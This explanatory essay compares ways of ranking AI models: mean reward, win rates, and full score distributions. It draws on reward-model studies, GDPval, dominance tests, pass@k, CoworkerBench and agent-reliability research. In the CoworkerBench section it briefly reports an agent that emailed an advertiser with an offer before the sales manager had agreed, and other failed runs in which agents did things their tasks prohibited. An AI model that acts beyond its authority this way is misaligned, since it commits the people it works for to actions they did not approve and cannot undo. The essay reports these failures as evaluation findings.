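Expected-utility theory allows for this because it averages utility, not dollars. Readers of the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard can make a similar adjustment by switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean, which ranks models by the average logarithm of the final balance. A run that ends near zero then sharply lowers a model's score. So the theorem supports ranking by the mean only after someone has chosen the right scale, and for many owners that scale isn't dollars.

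### Scores from different prompts

The scale is a bigger problem for reward models. Because Bradley-Terry training constrains only the differences between scores for the same prompt, we can add any constant c(x) to all the scores for prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt, and the model will fit the training data exactly as well:

new score of output y = r(x, y) + c(x)

These constants don't matter when two models answer the same prompts equally often. Suppose A averages 2 on one prompt and 3 on another, while B averages 1 and 2, so A leads by one point. If we add 10 to every score on the second prompt, both overall means rise by 5, and A still leads by one point. The hard win rate doesn't change either, as long as it compares outputs within a prompt.

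The constants do matter when the mix of prompts differs between the models. Suppose the second prompt supplies 40% of A's outputs and 60% of B's, as might happen if users choose which model to ask. A leads by 2.4 to 1.6 with the original scores, but B leads by 7.6 to 6.4 if 10 is added to every score on the second prompt. No one could tell from the choices that trained the reward model which set of scores is right.

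In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether the constants in real reward models are as arbitrary as this suggests. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, each with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all 1,512 responses. For each model, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30% of the pool (454 responses) and calculated their average human rating.

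They then "centered" the scores. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve reference answers, and subtracted the average score of those answers from the score of every response. This can't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but it can change which prompts the selected responses come from. If the constants were pure noise, removing them should have improved the selection or at least done no harm. Instead, the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models:

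| Reward model | Trained on | Selection replaced | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | choices | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | choices | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | choices | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

Randomly selected responses would have had an average rating of 2.83, while those selected using the original scores averaged 3.20 to 3.33. For the first model in the table, centering cut the advantage over random selection from about 0.44 to 0.11. With language models as judges, centering lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.098 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions, centering lowered the pass rate of the selected responses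 by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, centering made the selection worse for five of the six reward models.

The two largest losses were in models trained on choices, which doesn't constrain each prompt's constant. These models evidently still learned something about which prompts tend to get good answers. The most likely reason is that the network computes every score from the same weights and so can't set each prompt's constant separately, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

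But the constants are unreliable. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings. For five of the six models, the cut-off that selected 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer selected 46% to 60% of responses in HelpSteer2, so a given score doesn't mean the same thing in the two datasets.

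Training on ratings can give the constants a meaning. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the usual squared error between scores and ratings into two parts. The first covers differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second compares the prompt's average score with its average rating. They trained small reward models with both parts, with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and with only the first part. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger of these models selected responses rated 0.111 points higher when trained with the correct averages than with shuffled averages, and 0.118 points higher than with no averages.

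The models trained without averages were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but they selected worse responses from the whole pool. The benefit of centering may not carry over to training, since a preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with and without it. Centering is unnecessary for comparing two language models on a shared set of prompts, but it is needed to interpret one model's mean reward or to compare means from different prompt sets.

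### Whether scores have a scale at all

A more basic objection applies even on a single prompt. Sriraman and Block argue that if we only see which of two outputs people prefer, it isn't clear that there is any true numerical reward beyond the order of the outputs. They call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct". If only the order is real, any increasing transformation of the scores is just as good, and some transformations reverse the ranking by mean. In the opening example, changing only the score of 7 to 9 keeps the outputs in the same order but raises B's mean from 4.9 to 6.3, above A's 6.

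The ranking by mean score stays the same under every increasing transformation of the scores only if one model stochastically dominates the other. Otherwise, some increasing transformation puts A ahead and another puts B ahead. Sriraman and Block also show that a learned reward model can predict almost perfectly which output is better and still lead to a poor choice as measured by expected reward.

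Defenders of the mean can reply that preference data contain more than an ordering of outputs, because how often people disagree with each other and with themselves is also informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c equally often, both score gaps are 1, and they should prefer a to c 88% of the time. Stretching only one gap would give the wrong frequencies. With enough different outputs, the frequencies determine everything about the scores except the zero point, which can't affect a ranking by mean.

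This reply depends on the shape of the curve that links scores to choices. If we replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, an equally natural choice, the same two 73% preferences imply that people prefer a to c 89% of the time instead of 88%. It would take thousands of comparisons to detect that difference. But the curves differ more on large gaps, which are the ones that can make the mean and the win rate disagree. The gap for a 99.75% preference is six times the gap for a 73% preference on the logistic curve, but only about 4.6 times on the normal curve.

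Large gaps are also hard to measure. At a gap of 6, people choose the worse output about once in 400 comparisons, and at a gap of 8, about once in 3,000. Sriraman and Block note that the data needed to fit a Bradley-Terry model grows exponentially with the largest reward. If a judge always makes the same choice between two outputs, the data can't show how large the gap is, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. In practice, the estimated size of a large gap therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve and on how the network generalises.

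Even a correct Bradley-Terry scale might not measure value. It measures how consistently people prefer one output to another, which can differ from how much they care. Nearly everyone would choose a letter without a typo over the same letter with one, so the gap in scores would be large, though the typo may hardly matter. A medical answer with a dangerous error that most readers miss might lose only 55% of its comparisons.

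Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem instead sets the scale through choices between gambles. To learn whether A's steady 6 is better than B's mixture of 7s and 0s, one would ask users whether they prefer a certain 6-point answer to a 70% chance of a 7-point answer and a 30% chance of a 0-point one. Preference datasets that record only choices between two finished outputs don't contain that information. The expected-utility argument is therefore strongest where scores already measure something the user wants to add up, such as profit for an owner with many machines. For a reward model, the argument also needs the assumption that how consistently people prefer an output is a good measure of how much better it is.

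## The case for ranking by win rate

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which annotators choose one model's output over another's. A tester can calculate it directly from those choices, without fitting a curve or choosing a scale. It doesn't measure how much better one output is, so people who rank models by win rate don't need to assume that a consistent preference is a strong one. Annotators can also give ratings, as they did for HelpSteer, but one annotator may give a response a 3 and another may give it a 2, even when both agree about which response is better.

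If testers do have scores, the hard win rate depends only on the order of those scores. In the opening example, raising B's score from 7 to 9 gave B the higher mean but left its win rate at 70%.

A win rate also limits how much any one output can affect a model's score. Suppose a tester scores 500 outputs from each of two models, and a fault in the reward model gives one output 10,000 instead of 5. That model's mean rises by about 20 points, which could decide the ranking by itself, while its win rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points. The same limit applies when the 10,000 is genuine, such as the payment for one very lucrative job, so a win rate also gives little weight to rare outputs that really are that valuable.

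### A theorem about preference data

Zhang and Ranganath make a stronger claim: for someone who has only preference data, every sensible measure of a model is a kind of win rate. They begin with how such data arise:

1. Draw a prompt from some collection of prompts.
2. Draw an output b from the anchor.
3. Draw an output a from the model under test.
4. Ask a judge, who prefers a to b with probability p(a, b).

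Zhang and Ranganath define an evaluation as any rule that turns the prompts, the anchor, the model and the judge's probabilities into one number. The tester chooses the first three, and the probabilities depend on who does the judging. Zhang and Ranganath require the rule to meet two conditions.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest test, with one prompt, a model that always outputs a, and an anchor that always outputs b. The number must then equal h(p(a, b)) for some strictly increasing function h. An output that judges prefer to b 70% of the time must get a higher number than one they prefer 60% of the time, but the condition doesn't determine how much higher.

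Prevalence-consistency requires a mixture's number to be the weighted average of its components' numbers. If a model behaves like model 1 on 70% of requests and like model 2 on the rest, its number must be 0.7 times model 1's plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same goes for mixtures of prompts or anchors.

A measure without preference-consistency could give a model a high score for outputs that judges dislike. If the measure lacks prevalence-consistency, the score could depend mostly on outputs the model almost never writes, or on prompts the tester hardly used.

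The proof is short. Take one prompt and an anchor that always gives b, and let the model give a₁ with probability 0.7 and a₂ with probability 0.3. This model is a mixture of one that always gives a₁ and one that always gives a₂. By prevalence-consistency, its number is 0.7 times the first model's number plus 0.3 times the second's. By preference-consistency, those numbers are h(p(a₁, b)) and h(p(a₂, b)), so the total is an average of h over the model's outputs. Splitting up the anchor and the prompts in the same way gives

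h-win rate of A over B = E[h(p(a, b))]

where the average runs over prompts and over outputs of both models. No other measure meets both conditions. When h(p) = p, the formula is the soft win rate, which Zhang and Ranganath call simply the win rate.

The theorem rules out some measures that people use. One is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in an existing dataset that a model puts in the right order. It fails prevalence-consistency because the model might never write any of the outputs in those pairs. A model can therefore improve its ranking accuracy while the outputs it gives to users get worse.

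### What the theorem leaves open

Zhang and Ranganath's conditions don't determine h, and one choice of h brings back the mean. Let h be the logit, which turns a probability into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two scores, so

logit-win rate of A over B = E[r(a) − r(b)] = mean reward of A − mean reward of B

If every model on a leaderboard is compared with the same anchor B, B's mean reward is constant, so ranking by the logit-win rate is the same as ranking by mean reward. Zhang and Ranganath point this out and credit the identity to *A general theoretical paradigm to understand learning from human preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the theorem therefore permits both the mean and the plain win rate, and gives no reason to prefer either.

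Zhang and Ranganath object that the Bradley-Terry model may not hold. If it doesn't, no set of scores reproduces the judge's log-odds, and the mean of the fitted scores loses its justification. But testers could still average the log-odds directly, as long as no preference is completely certain, since its log-odds would be infinite. Someone who likes the weight that the mean puts on large differences can therefore keep it without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

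The hard win rate fails preference-consistency whenever judges are unsure. It corresponds to a function h that jumps from 0 to 1 at a probability of one half. This function isn't strictly increasing, because an output that 51% of judges prefer gets the same credit as one that 99% prefer. If the judge always makes the same choice between the same two outputs, the hard and soft win rates are equal and the theorem covers both.

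Zhang and Ranganath also show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, every h leads to the same best possible model. The output with the highest reward has the best chance of beating any given rival output, so a model that always produces it has the highest h-win rate for every h and every anchor. This result doesn't help much in ranking existing models, which all fall short of that ideal in different ways. If we treat the scores in the opening example as Bradley-Terry scores, B has the higher h-win rate when h(p) = p, but A does when h is the logit.

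Prevalence-consistency also excludes quantiles and most measures of bad outcomes. Suppose judges prefer every output of model 1 to the anchor's 90% of the time, and every output of model 2 only 10% of the time. A service sends 95% of its requests to model 1 and 5% to model 2. With h(p) = p, the service must score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Its median output would score 90%, and the worst 5% of its outputs would average 10%. Both measures therefore break the rule, though a hospital might well want to know about the worst 5%.

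Counting the outputs that fall below some minimum standard follows this rule, because such counts average over mixtures. But it gives every output above the standard the same credit, so it fails preference-consistency.

The theorem can't be an argument against these measures, since it excludes them by assumption. The assumption is close to the one behind the mean. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the independence axiom to show that a rational person averages over outcomes, while Zhang and Ranganath require the averaging from the start. Any h-win rate against a fixed anchor is itself a mean score, where an output's score is the average of h(p(a, b)) over the anchor's outputs. Supporters of the mean and the soft win rate therefore agree that testers should average something, but disagree about what to average.

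### Near-certain preferences

The logit and the plain probability differ most when judges almost always agree:

| How often judges prefer the output | Credit with h(p) = p | Credit with the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 6.91 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the plain credit but 2.31 to the logit credit, as much as going from 50% to 91%.

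Win rate and logit-win rate, the mean log-odds of winning, can rank two models differently. Suppose judges prefer each of model F's outputs to the anchor's 90% of the time. They prefer half of model G's outputs to the anchor's 99.9% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. F has the higher win rate, 90% to 87.5%, but G has the higher logit-win rate, 4.00 to 2.20.

Which model is better depends on why nearly all the judges agree. The 99.9% is the rate at which judges agree about one pair of outputs, so it doesn't measure how often G makes mistakes. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and its scores measure value, such agreement indicates a very large difference in quality, and G deserves the credit. If judges agree because the difference is easy to see, such as a typo, G gets a lot of credit for a very small improvement.

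Careless judges are a practical reason to prefer the plain win rate to an average of log-odds. Suppose judges press the wrong button in 1% of comparisons. A true preference of 99.9% is then measured as 98.9%, and a true preference of 99% as 98.0%. The gap in win rate barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.88 percentage points, but the gap in log-odds shrinks from 2.31 to 0.60. A tester who averages log-odds would need to know the error rate very accurately to recover the true gap.

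### What comparisons can check

Sriraman and Block arrive at the win rate by asking what testers can measure. Nobody observes the true numerical reward of an essay, so testers can check a reward model only against choices. The check that Sriraman and Block propose uses pairs of outputs drawn from one reference model. For outputs y and y′, let

φ(y, y′) = 1 if y scores higher, ½ if the two tie, and 0 if y scores lower

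The pairwise error is the average absolute difference between φ calculated with the reward model's scores and φ calculated with the true scores. Before averaging, a reversed pair adds 1 to the total, and a pair tied under only one set of scores adds ½.

Earlier theoretical work assumed instead that the squared error, the average squared gap between the learned score and the true one, was small. Calculating it requires true scores, which testers rarely have. Doubling every learned score also changes the squared error, even though the reward model would still pick the same output from any set. It doesn't change the pairwise error, which depends only on the order of the scores.

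A low squared error doesn't guarantee a low pairwise error either. In one of Sriraman and Block's constructions, a few outputs have a very high true score and the rest lie in a narrow band. For each output, the reward model randomly adds or subtracts a small amount, equal to twice the width of the band. If 90% of the outputs are in the band, 81% of pairs come entirely from it. In half of those pairs, one score is raised and the other lowered, so the raised output ranks higher whichever is better, and the ranking is wrong half the time. The pairwise error is therefore at least 20%, however narrow the band. Supporters of the mean could use the same example against the win rate, since the mistakes are all between outputs of almost equal quality.

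Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in mean reward. In a numerical version of their construction, suppose a reward model gives the top score to 10% of the reference model's outputs and zero to the rest. Most of the top-scored outputs have a true reward of V, but some, making up 0.1% of all outputs, have a true reward of zero. Every output outside the top 10% also has a true reward of zero.

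The reward model misjudges only the pairs that contain exactly one dud, and each mistake is a tie, which counts as half an error. The pairwise error is therefore 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.1%. An algorithm that chooses outputs using the learned scores can't tell the top outputs apart, so if it picks evenly among them, it picks a dud 1% of the time. Its mean reward is 0.99V, while a perfect choice would give V. If V is 10, the loss is 0.1. If V is a million, the loss is 10,000, although the pairwise error is the same.

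A cleverer algorithm wouldn't avoid this loss, because the proof puts the duds where the algorithm picks most often. The loss in win rate, by contrast, doesn't depend on V. A perfect choice has a win rate of 95.05% against the reference model, and the algorithm has 94.55%. More generally, Sriraman and Block prove that if a model makes no output more than M times as likely as the reference model does, its true win rate against the reference model differs from the one calculated with learned scores by at most M times the pairwise error.

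The proof about mean reward assumes that scores have no upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, the algorithm in this example could never lose more than a tenth of a point. The result also gives little support to anyone who doubts that true numerical rewards exist, since a large loss in a meaningless number harms no one. If the rewards are real, such as money, a reward model that orders outputs almost perfectly can still cost its owner a large sum, and the owner should find a way to measure V. The result favours the win rate only where comparisons are the best data available.

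### GDPval

Professional work is a plausible example of such a setting. The tasks in GDPval come from 44 occupations and took experienced professionals an average of seven hours each. The work they produce includes legal documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs. Scoring all of these on one numerical scale seems very hard, but a lawyer can say which of two legal memos is better. Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness.

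The researchers sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks, and three professionals compared each sample with a human expert's work without knowing which was which. The average comparison took more than an hour, yet two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so comparisons between good pieces of work are far from certain.

By April 2026, scores were much higher than the original paper's best of 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these rates of wins or ties:

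| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, EconoTimes reported in October 2026, but it still uses the test in its research. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on GDPval with the growth in businesses' use of the company's strongest models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more tended to increase their use faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This is weak evidence that the win rate tracks usefulness, because a correlation of this size across so few departments could easily be chance.

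The win rate doesn't show how bad the losses were. Patwardhan and colleagues investigated this separately for GPT-5 by giving its losing work to other professionals, who rated it as follows:

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but worse than the expert's | about 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic if someone used it | about 3% |
| Better than the expert's after all | 23% |

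"Catastrophic" covered work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% in the paper, so at most 61% of its comparisons were losses, and at most 1.8% were catastrophic losses. Its win rate would have been the same if all its losses had been acceptable.

The difference could easily matter more than the win rate. The paper estimates that an expert's time costs $361 for an average task. If a firm used GPT-5's work unchecked and each catastrophic error cost it $20,000, those errors alone would cost up to $366 per task, which is more than paying the expert.

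Small defects can also decide comparisons. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A longer prompt that told the model to check its formatting removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients may care about such defects, and graders were right to notice them, but win rate counts a loss over a black square the same as a loss over a wrong diagnosis.

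### When only winning counts

In some activities, such as the board game Go, the margin of victory doesn't matter. The player with more points at the end wins, even if only by half a point. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves by estimating its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was ahead, it often gave up points to make the win safer. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first of their three games.

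Suppose a program can choose between two moves. After the cautious move, it wins by 1 point with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by 10. After the ambitious move, it wins by 30 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses by 10. The average margin is 22 points for the ambitious move and 0.45 for the cautious one. A player who wants to win should choose the cautious move, but a program that maximised its average margin would choose the ambitious one and lose four times as often.

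Supporters of the mean can accept all of this, because the mean score is the win rate if a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. The example shows only that points on the board are the wrong score for Go. Some strong programs do take the margin into account. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu introduced in 2019, mostly maximises its chance of winning but adds a smaller bonus for points, which levels off as the lead grows. When a game is nearly decided, every reasonable move has almost the same chance of winning, but the bonus still separates good moves from sloppy ones.

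Language models are sometimes in the same position as a Go player. A company that uses a model to write a bid for a contract gets nothing for coming a close second. A user who sees two answers side by side and keeps the better one loses little if the other is terrible. But most people ask one model and use whatever comes back. Their answer has no rival to beat, and B's occasional zero in the opening example would leave them with a useless answer.

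Margins can also drop out when someone checks the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected cost = model's fee + cost of review + (1 − win rate) × cost of doing the job by hand

A review costs $86 on average, and GPT-5's fee was less than a dollar. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected cost is about $307, compared with $361 for an expert working alone. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would raise the cost to about $402. A model starts to save money at a win rate of about 24%. Every rejected output costs the same, however bad it is, so the win rate is all the expert needs to know about the model's quality.

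This holds only if the reviewer catches every serious mistake, and the paper warns that its estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic ones. The formula also assumes that the expert rejects anything worse than their own work, but most of GPT-5's losing outputs were usable. If the expert redid only the 29% that graders rated bad or catastrophic, the expected cost would fall from $307 to about $151, a saving that can't be calculated from the win rate alone.

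## The case for reporting the whole distribution

Mean reward and win rate both leave out facts that some users need. In the opening example, someone who can only use answers that score at least 5 needs to know that model A always gives one and that model B fails 30% of the time. They can't learn this from the means of 6 and 4.9, or from B's win rate of 70%. People who favour reporting the whole distribution want testers to publish enough data for each user to find the number that matters to them. If there is room for only one number, they would choose it to fit the use.

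### Curves, quantiles and worst cases

One complete report is a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of outputs scoring above each threshold. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended it for comparing programs that learn to play video games, because a few enormous scores can dominate the mean. With M tasks and N runs per task, the curve's height at threshold t is

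profile(t) = (number of runs scoring above t) / (M × N)

In the opening example, A's curve stays at 100% until the threshold reaches 6, then drops to zero. B's curve stays at 70% from 0 up to 7, then drops to zero. Users can look up the curve's height at their own threshold. The median is the threshold where the curve falls through 50%. A single outlying score can change the height at any threshold by at most 1/(MN).

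A quantile answers the reverse question. The 10% quantile, for example, is the lowest score that at least 10% of outputs fail to exceed. Writing Q(s) for the quantile at share s, the average of the worst share p of outputs is

worst-p average = (1/p) × ∫₀ᵖ Q(s) ds

With 200 outputs, a tester can calculate the worst-10% average by sorting them and averaging the lowest 20. These summaries disagree about the opening example:

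| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 4.9 |
| Median | 6 | 7 |
| Interquartile mean | 6 | 6.3 |
| 10% quantile | 6 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 6 | 0 |
| Share scoring at least 5 | 100% | 70% |
| Share scoring at least 7 | 0% | 70% |

The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it as a single-number summary because outliers barely affect it and it varies less than the median when there are few runs. But it discards most of B's failures, so B comes out ahead of A.

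A quantile can hide failures too. If B failed 5% of the time instead of 30%, its 10% quantile would be 7, but the average of its worst 10% of outputs would be 3.5, because half of them would score 0.

### Second-order dominance

Neither model in the opening example stochastically dominates the other in the sense used so far, called first-order dominance. A is more likely to score above 5, but B is more likely to score above 6.5. Second-order dominance is a weaker condition that can still rank them. It compares how far each model falls short of a threshold on average:

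shortfall(t) = E[max(t − X, 0)]

A model second-order dominates another if its shortfall is no larger at any threshold. Equivalently, its worst-p average is at least as high for every p from 0 to 1. A's worst-p average is always 6, while B's is 0 up to p = 0.3 and then rises to 4.9 at p = 1. A therefore second-order dominates B, even though A loses 70% of their comparisons.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that if one model second-order dominates another, every risk-averse user should prefer it or be indifferent. Risk-averse here means wanting higher scores but valuing each extra point no more than the one before. First-order dominance gives the same guarantee for every user who wants higher scores, including those who like risk.

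Testers sometimes adjust for risk by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, but this can penalise a model for doing well. Suppose one model always scores 5, and another scores 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1. The second model never scores lower than the first, and its mean is 6. But its standard deviation is 3, so its adjusted score is 3, compared with 5 for the first model.

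### Dominance tests for language models

Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics. They converted each metric into a percentile among all the models' outputs, then scored each output by the geometric mean of its eight percentiles.

Exact dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so the researchers measured how badly each pair of models violated it. For first-order dominance of A over B, their measure is

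violation ratio = ∫ max(Q_B(s) − Q_A(s), 0)² ds / ∫ (Q_A(s) − Q_B(s))² ds

where the integrals run over s from 0 to 1. In the opening example, A's quantiles are 6 points higher over the lowest 30% of outputs and 1 point lower over the rest. The violation ratio is therefore (0.7 × 1²) / (0.3 × 6² + 0.7 × 1²), or about 6%. A ratio of 0% would mean that A dominates B. The second-order version replaces each quantile with the running total of all the quantiles up to that point.

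Nitsure and colleagues ranked 12 models by averaging each model's violation ratios against the other 11, and tested the differences by resampling the data. Flan-T5 moved the most, from 6th by mean win rate to 11th by the first-order test and last by the second-order test. StableLM fell from 8th by mean win rate to 11th by the second-order test. The other ten models stayed in almost the same order. When the researchers used ChatGPT's judgements instead of the automatic metrics, the second-order test also put Flan-T5 and StableLM in the bottom two places.

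These models are long out of date, so the result is now useful mainly as a demonstration. It also isn't a clean test of the win rate as defined here. One of the paper's two formulas for mean win rate counts the rivals with a lower average score, which ranks models in the same order as the mean when there is only one combined score. The other counts the prompts on which a model beats every rival.

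### Repeated attempts

Even a complete profile of a model's scores can miss something if it pools the tasks. Suppose an erratic agent solves every task with probability 0.7, and a steady agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest. They have the same mean, the same performance profile, and a 50% win rate against each other. But someone who runs each task three times would notice a big difference:

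| | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 0.7 | 0.973 | 0.343 |
| Steady agent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If ρ is the agent's chance of solving a given task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of ρᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. The erratic and steady agents are the two extremes, so any other agent with a mean of 0.7 has a pass^3 between 0.343 and 0.7 and a pass@3 between 0.7 and 0.973.

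Testers therefore can't calculate either measure from the overall mean, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out. They have to estimate it for each task and then average. If an agent succeeds in C of N runs on a task, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

pass^k ≈ (C choose k) / (N choose k)

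Suppose an agent solves a task in three of five runs. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains two failures, so the estimate for pass@2 is 0.9. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, but this shortcut overestimates the true value on average.

Milletarì and Kundu also show that a model can improve on one measure and barely change on another. They compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, on about 500 business tasks in five areas. The mean pass rate rose in every area, by 4 to 14.5 percentage points, but pass@20 hardly changed. Fine-tuning probably helped mostly by making the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

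### CoworkerBench

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do everyday office work reliably. Each agent spends a simulated working day in an organisation where other language models play its colleagues. Most of the work is technically easy, but it is hard to know what the agent may decide, promise or share. A run passes only if the agent meets every requirement of the task.

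The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. If its chance of success had been 68.2% on every task, these figures would have been about 97% and 32%. If it had always solved the same tasks, both would have been about 68%. The actual figures are between these extremes. The agent reliably solves or fails some tasks and solves others only sometimes.

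In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. In two of three runs, it emailed an advertiser to offer a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. It can't unsend that email, so a success on another run wouldn't help the station. Of the 32 tasks that this agent solved in some runs but not others, 16 had a failed run in which it did something the task prohibited.

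The order of the agents also depends on the measure. All of these ran at the highest effort tested:

| | Single run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-6 Astra is 3 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on a single run and 16 points ahead when all three runs must succeed, but 10 points behind when one success is enough. Barres and colleagues warn that many differences between agents aren't statistically significant, so the exact order is less certain than the large gaps between columns.

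The middle column matters only to a user who can recognise a successful run. That is easy when software tests determine success, but much harder here. Barres and colleagues asked five language models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the task's requirements. Four of the five missed more than half of the failed runs. A manager who relied on such a judge to pick the best of three runs would often keep a bad one.

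With more attempts, the gap can be even wider. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a GPT-5-based agent that attempted each task ten times in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. It solved about 42% only sometimes and never solved about 22%.

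Some of this inconsistency comes from unclear task instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. Removing randomness from sampling raised pass^3 for two smaller models but lowered it for a third.

### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that repeated success is only one part of reliability. They borrow four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and answer them with twelve metrics:

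- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it succeeds, and is it higher for successes than for failures?
- Safety: how often does it break a rule, and how serious are the violations?

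The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks, one covering general research tasks and the other customer service. Accuracy improved much more than reliability over this period. Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the research tasks. Newer models had better-calibrated confidence and broke fewer rules, but were only slightly more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

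Consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. If ρ is the success rate on a task, the paper's measure of consistent outcomes is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2ρ − 1)²

The erratic agent described above scores 0.16 and the steady agent scores 1, but an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this because they want to measure reliability separately from ability, so a buyer needs a measure of each.

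The paper averages the first three dimensions into an overall score but leaves out safety, because an average could hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. However, the safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the expected severity of violations, with a low-severity violation counting as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. One high-severity violation in 100 tasks therefore gives the same score, 0.99, as four low-severity ones. Readers can tell these cases apart only because the paper also reports frequency and severity separately.

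### Crossing curves and unmade decisions

Dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked. Agarwal and colleagues note that when a benchmark has many tasks, first-order dominance is rare because the curves often cross. On Atari games, for example, the algorithm IQN was more likely than Rainbow to score above high thresholds but less likely to score above low ones.

Second-order dominance ranks more pairs, but it requires the better model to have a mean and a worst score at least as high as the other's. Raising B's top score from 7 to 9 in the opening example gives B the higher mean but not a higher worst score, so neither model dominates, even though a buyer needs help choosing in such cases.

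Nitsure and colleagues' violation ratio can rank any two different distributions, but it lacks the guarantee that made dominance attractive. It can also favour the riskier model. In the earlier pair, A always scores 5, while B usually scores 4 but scores 40 one time in ten. The first-order ratio squares the gaps, so B's rare 35-point lead counts for far more than its frequent one-point deficit, and B violates dominance by less than 1%. The second-order ratio narrowly favours A. A tester who uses either ratio is still relying on a single number, and the choice of ratio determines how much large gaps matter.

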